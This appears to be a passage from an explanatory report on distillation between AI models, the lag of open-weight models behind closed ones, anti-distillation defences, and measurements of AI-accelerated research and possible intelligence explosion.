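The same channels can also spread fixes. A fleet's robots can all download a corrected policy, and one agent's warning about a changed website can help the others avoid the same failure. Useful skills can also pass through unrelated data. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, student models got better at maths after training on number lists from a teacher model that had been trained on maths.

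Cautious behaviour can also spread, though it isn't always useful. Dang and colleagues took the student model trained by the teacher that preferred reversible actions and tested it on tasks that called for deletion. The student chose a reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model. It may simply have imitated the teacher's reversible actions, because the filter had removed only destructive ones. Reversible actions were the wrong choice for these tasks, so a safety habit may need correcting after it spreads.

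A common model is easier to test and repair than many different ones, because developers can concentrate all their testing on one system and fix every copy with one update. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different model, and each model independently has a 1% chance of a serious fault that testing missed. The chance that at least one hospital has a faulty model is 63%. If all 100 use the same model, the chance is only 1%, but the fault would affect every hospital. The expected number of affected hospitals is one in both cases. If the hospitals use different models, though, the others can probably keep working while one repairs its system.

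The evidence on shared errors weakens the case for variety, because different models would still have many of the same faults and each would need its own repair. The case for a common model depends on updates reaching every system that has the fault. An update replaces the weights in copies of the model, but it doesn't change student models that other companies have already distilled from it. Those companies would have to know which teacher their model was trained on, find out that the teacher had a fault, and test and retrain the student themselves.

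## What does learning from other AI systems do to the pace of progress?

The effect of distillation on the pace of progress depends on whose progress one measures. A company that distils a stronger model gets that model's skills, and perhaps its faults, much sooner than it could through its own research, but the best model in the world does not improve as a result.

Suppose the best robot packs 95% of boxes correctly and a rival company's robot packs 80%. If the rival copies the better policy, its robot also reaches 95%. The average rises by 7.5 points, but the best success rate is still 95%. If the two companies then run a hundred robots and pool the attempts, both will improve sooner than they would with one robot each. The best success rate rises only if the robots learn something from those attempts that neither policy contained, such as how to close a new kind of lid. Once every company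 has the best policy, copying can't help any further, but the success rate can keep rising as long as the robots have something new to learn.

### A simple model of repeated improvement

Suppose the first round of improvement gains 10 points on some scale, and each later round gains f times as much as the round before. After n rounds, the total gain is

10 · (1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f)

or simply 10n if f is exactly 1.

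| f | Gain after 5 rounds | Gain after 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | none |
| 1.1 | 61.1 | 159.4 | none |

Progress fades if f is below 1, continues steadily at 1 and accelerates above 1. Small differences in f have large effects, but only very precise tests could distinguish 0.9 from 1.1 after two or three rounds.

The value of f also depends on the scale. If one round of learning cuts a robot's failure rate from 40% to 20% and the next cuts it to 10%, the gains are 20 points and then 10, so f is 0.5. But each round halves the failure rate, so f is 1 if we count halvings. Both values are correct, so a claim that progress is accelerating means little without a scale.

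Rounds can also get shorter. If f is 0.9 and each round takes 80% as long as the one before, the gain per month rises by 12.5% from one round to the next. The total still can't exceed 100 points, and all the rounds together would take at most five times as long as the first. A system's progress can therefore be accelerating even when the system is close to its limit.

Learning from experience usually brings diminishing returns. Suppose error is proportional to E^(−0.3), where E is the total amount of experience. Halving the error then takes about ten times as much total experience (2^(1/0.3)). Each further halving needs ten times as much new experience as the one before, so it takes longer unless the system gathers experience ten times as fast. Real exponents vary. The failure rates in Levine and colleagues' grasping experiment fit an exponent of about −0.48, which means each halving takes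 a little over four times as much total experience, though some of the improvement may have come from better attempts rather than more of them.

If error falls as a power of practice time with an exponent of −0.3, a hundred robots that practise for as long as one robot will have about a quarter of its error. If the fleet then stays the same size, halving the error again takes nine times as long as all the practice so far. A larger fleet therefore brings a one-time gain. Copies of a model that pool their gradients benefit even less from adding more copies, because extra copies eventually stop reducing the number of training steps needed.

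The gain could repeat if better policies led to larger fleets. A robot that fails less often is easier to sell, and every robot sold can collect more experience. But for the halvings to continue at a steady rate, each one would have to bring ten times as many robots into use. That might happen once, when a robot first becomes reliable enough for paid work, but it seems unlikely to happen many times in a row.

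To estimate f, researchers would need to run several rounds with the same budget, record how long each took, and measure the results with a test not used in training. To estimate the exponent, they would need to train copies of one system on different amounts of the same kind of experience. The self-training loops in studies such as *StudyBench* levelled off, which means f had fallen well below 1. But those studies kept model size and training method fixed, while developers of frontier models change both from one generation to the next.

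### How far behind are the followers?

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others sell access to closed models, whose weights they keep private. The best models are closed, so researchers often measure how fast followers catch up by how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap between developers could be larger, because a company may use a closed model internally before releasing it.

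Other measurements give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months for a model released in June, down from six to ten months for earlier models.

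The measured lag depends as much on the choice of test as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so a lag of three or four months probably understates how far behind the followers are.

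Extending the trend is an unreliable way to predict when the lag will disappear. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to one general index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Raschka measured the lag that day and got three months. Dborin had doubted the prediction himself, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Extrapolating from Mozilla's figures would be the same mistake. The length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months in those figures, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag would vanish in about 11 months if both trends continued.

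The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. In Epoch AI's data, a lag of four months corresponded to 8 points on its index. If the frontier began to rise twice as fast and followers stayed four months behind, the difference would grow to 16 points, even though followers would also end up improving twice as fast as before.

### How much of the catching up is distillation?

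AI companies have complained that competitors distil their models without permission. In 2026, Anthropic reported large campaigns that used many accounts to collect its models' answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) says the campaigns concentrated on a few valuable skills, including reasoning, tool use and coding. A student model can learn these skills well from a teacher model's text. Diao and colleagues argue that such copying weakens the incentive to pay for basic research.

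One reply to such complaints is that AI companies trained their own models on text by people who never agreed to it, so their objection to unpermitted learning is selective. This reply is about fairness and leaves open whether distillation explains how followers keep up. Another reply is that a large volume of similar questions doesn't prove distillation, since a company testing a rival's model sends those too. The company making the complaint could answer this by publishing what it found.

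Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public 64 days after the closed model it matched, which suggests that learning from that model explains only part of Kimi's ability. That may be long enough to collect the model's answers and use them in the last stages of training, but it is very short for building a large model from scratch. Most of Kimi's ability must therefore have come from other sources, which could include its developer's own training, published research, or distillation from older models.

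The distribution of computing power makes some kind of copying more plausible. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with much less. Distillation is one way to do that, because copying a skill can take a small fraction of the computation needed to find it, but more efficient training methods would have the same effect. Computing power also isn't the only factor, since Amazon has a great deal of it and its open-weight model was about three months further behind than Kimi.

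Followers may lag more on private benchmarks because they copied particular skills instead of developing broad ability, but tuning to public benchmarks could also explain the larger lag. The larger lag in cybersecurity is slightly better evidence of distillation, because closed models often refuse to help with attacks, which leaves less for a student model to copy. But followers may also have put less work into cybersecurity.

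None of this gives a percentage. To get one, a developer could train two copies of an open-weight model with the same budget, one with answers from closed models and one without, and see how many months of progress separate them. Effective defences against distillation would also provide a natural experiment. If distillation matters a lot, open-weight models should fall further behind closed ones after the defences take effect.

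### What defences against distillation try to do

The simplest defence is to watch for accounts that send too many similar questions, but distillers can avoid detection by spreading their questions over hundreds of accounts. Diao and colleagues' method makes the extra accounts less useful. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a number called the seed determines these choices. Their system sets the seed from the meaning of the question and the number of similar questions the account has already asked.

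If a distiller asks the same question once from each of 50 accounts, it normally gets 50 independent answers. With this method, every account uses the same seed and gets the same answer, so the distiller learns no more than it would from one account. A user with a single account still gets independent answers with the usual probabilities, so they notice no difference. In theory, the gap between a student's error on its training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n independent answers, so 50 accounts would normally make the gap about seven times smaller than one account would. The simplest version of the method removes that advantage. The method worked in tests on images, mathematics and code, but it only correlates the answers to similar questions, so a distiller whose accounts all asked about different things would lose much less.

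In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to rewrite the teacher's reasoning so that it still makes sense and reaches the right answer but is bad training material. This reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, with larger drops for more capable students, and did not make the teacher's own answers less accurate. But a customer who reads the reasoning to check an answer also gets the rewritten version.

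Ma and colleagues can also use rewriting to add a watermark, which links a trigger phrase to a particular response. A student trained on the rewritten text learns the link, so the teacher's owner can test a suspected student with a few questions. This test produced almost no false alarms. A watermark gives a company evidence for a complaint, but it doesn't prevent anyone from copying the teacher's skill.

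*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* describes a more general weakness of defences that spoil the training text. If a student can practise on problems with a verifier after imitating that text, its own successes can correct what the text taught it. Such defences may therefore make copying harder without preventing it, and work worst for mathematics and code, where good verifiers exist.

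### Is AI research raising the frontier faster?

A leading AI system can't advance the frontier by copying one that knows less. Companies now hope to advance it faster by using AI systems to do AI research, but the figures they publish about this work don't measure what AI systems learn from one another.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public measurements, including the share of research and development that AI does. The company estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its own AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records into 542 categories. Claude investigated how the work in each category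 was done, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

A model that rates its own role may overstate it. But if Anthropic used the same method for both months, the bias would affect both, so the rise between them is better evidence than the level in either month. The 26% also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest of the work took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Any larger gain would have to come from the work that Claude and people do together.

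METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the pace of progress directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, reviewed internal data, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The main evidence was an index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

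That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

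Companies' summaries can also be misleading. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but it would have been more informative to say that the factor was about two.

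A single model can have a large effect on such estimates. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's own index after the company added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Growth rose by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warned at the time that Mythos was one data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training computation. METR's later estimate is stronger evidence than the April jump because it covers more models and treats computation separately.

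Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. But in November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

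These statements may not conflict. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company needs ever more research effort to keep a steady pace, and AI could provide much of that added effort without speeding up progress. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer work, or using a broad definition of recursive self-improvement. His remark is weaker evidence than the October report because it included no measurement.

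An earlier acceleration bears more directly on how AI systems learn. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI still did little of the research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these developments caused the acceleration, but it suggests that better ways for models to learn can speed up progress at the frontier even without AI doing the research.

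### Could progress become explosive?

In the simple model, machines that design ever better machines, as I. J. Good imagined, lead to an intelligence explosion only if f stays at 1 or above. The philosopher David Chalmers stated this assumption explicitly in 2010, writing that an increase in intelligence must bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

The case for faster progress now rests on how much AI already helps with research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced research results about 20% of the time on one benchmark in 2024 and had nearly mastered it fifteen months later. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from the code figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective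 output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful now that code is so easy to write, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Speeding up researchers doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, since experiments also need computing power and time to run. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress through higher productivity would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean about a fortyfold speed-up of labour and disputes it, guessing that about fivefold would be enough. If the pace grows as a power of the labour speed-up, the exponent is about 0.19 on Anthropic's view and 0.43 on Redwood's. A tenfold speed-up of labour would then make progress about 1.5 or 2.7 times as fast, respectively. Both estimates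 are guesses, and much of the disagreement about an explosion depends on them.

Experiments on workers could narrow the range, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) had been timing software developers with and without AI tools, and found that many now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. Those who still take part probably gain the least from it.

The main argument against an explosion is that discoveries get harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Supporters of an explosion can reply that chips kept improving because the number of researchers grew, and that a company can add AI researchers much faster by copying them. But the copies would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. New AI computing capacity is doubling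 every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues, but software can be copied far faster than that.

A second objection is that research includes work without a clear right answer. Demis Hassabis, whose company's AlphaZero taught itself chess, told Axios in January that the real world is far messier than a game. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* a test of six AI models on 11 realistic tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including graphics and short research articles. The models could not yet automate that work. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show how much AI speeds up deciding what to try next.

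However, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

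It now looks more likely than not that progress at Anthropic has accelerated, but that doesn't show whether f is above 1. METR compared one period with the one before it, and a single doubling of the pace could be the first of many or all that current methods provide. Repeating the comparison over the next few periods would be much more informative than the first comparison was.

### What the forecasts mean for learning from other systems

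*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on November 10, 2026, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. The project's forecasters estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the forecast depends on the same kind of uncertain measurement as METR's.

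If they are right, learning from other systems will not be the main cause, but it will determine how quickly the gains spread. Followers that stay a few months behind would get each advance soon after the leader, and more progress would happen in those months. Distillation could also slow the leader down by reducing what it earns from an advance, or push it to release the next one sooner. Which effect is larger depends on economics and can't be determined from the technical results.

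The leader could also gain from experience that followers can't copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may be able to train directly on feedback from their users. A company with more users would collect more of this feedback, improve faster and attract even more users. This would widen its lead, and because the feedback comes from real tasks, it could also make the best systems more capable. Diminishing returns would still apply, so the company's lead might grow more slowly than its supply of data.

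AI researchers could make this kind of learning more efficient. If they improved the exponent from −0.3 to −0.4, halving the error would take 5.7 times as much experience instead of ten times as much. Four halvings would then take about a thousand times as much instead of ten thousand. For language models that practise on mathematics or code, more computing power can supply much of that experience. A robot that packs a phone still needs two or three minutes for each attempt. Even a rapid acceleration in AI research would therefore probably reach physical skills later than mathematics or code, unless the researchers also built simulators good enough to replace most of the real practice.
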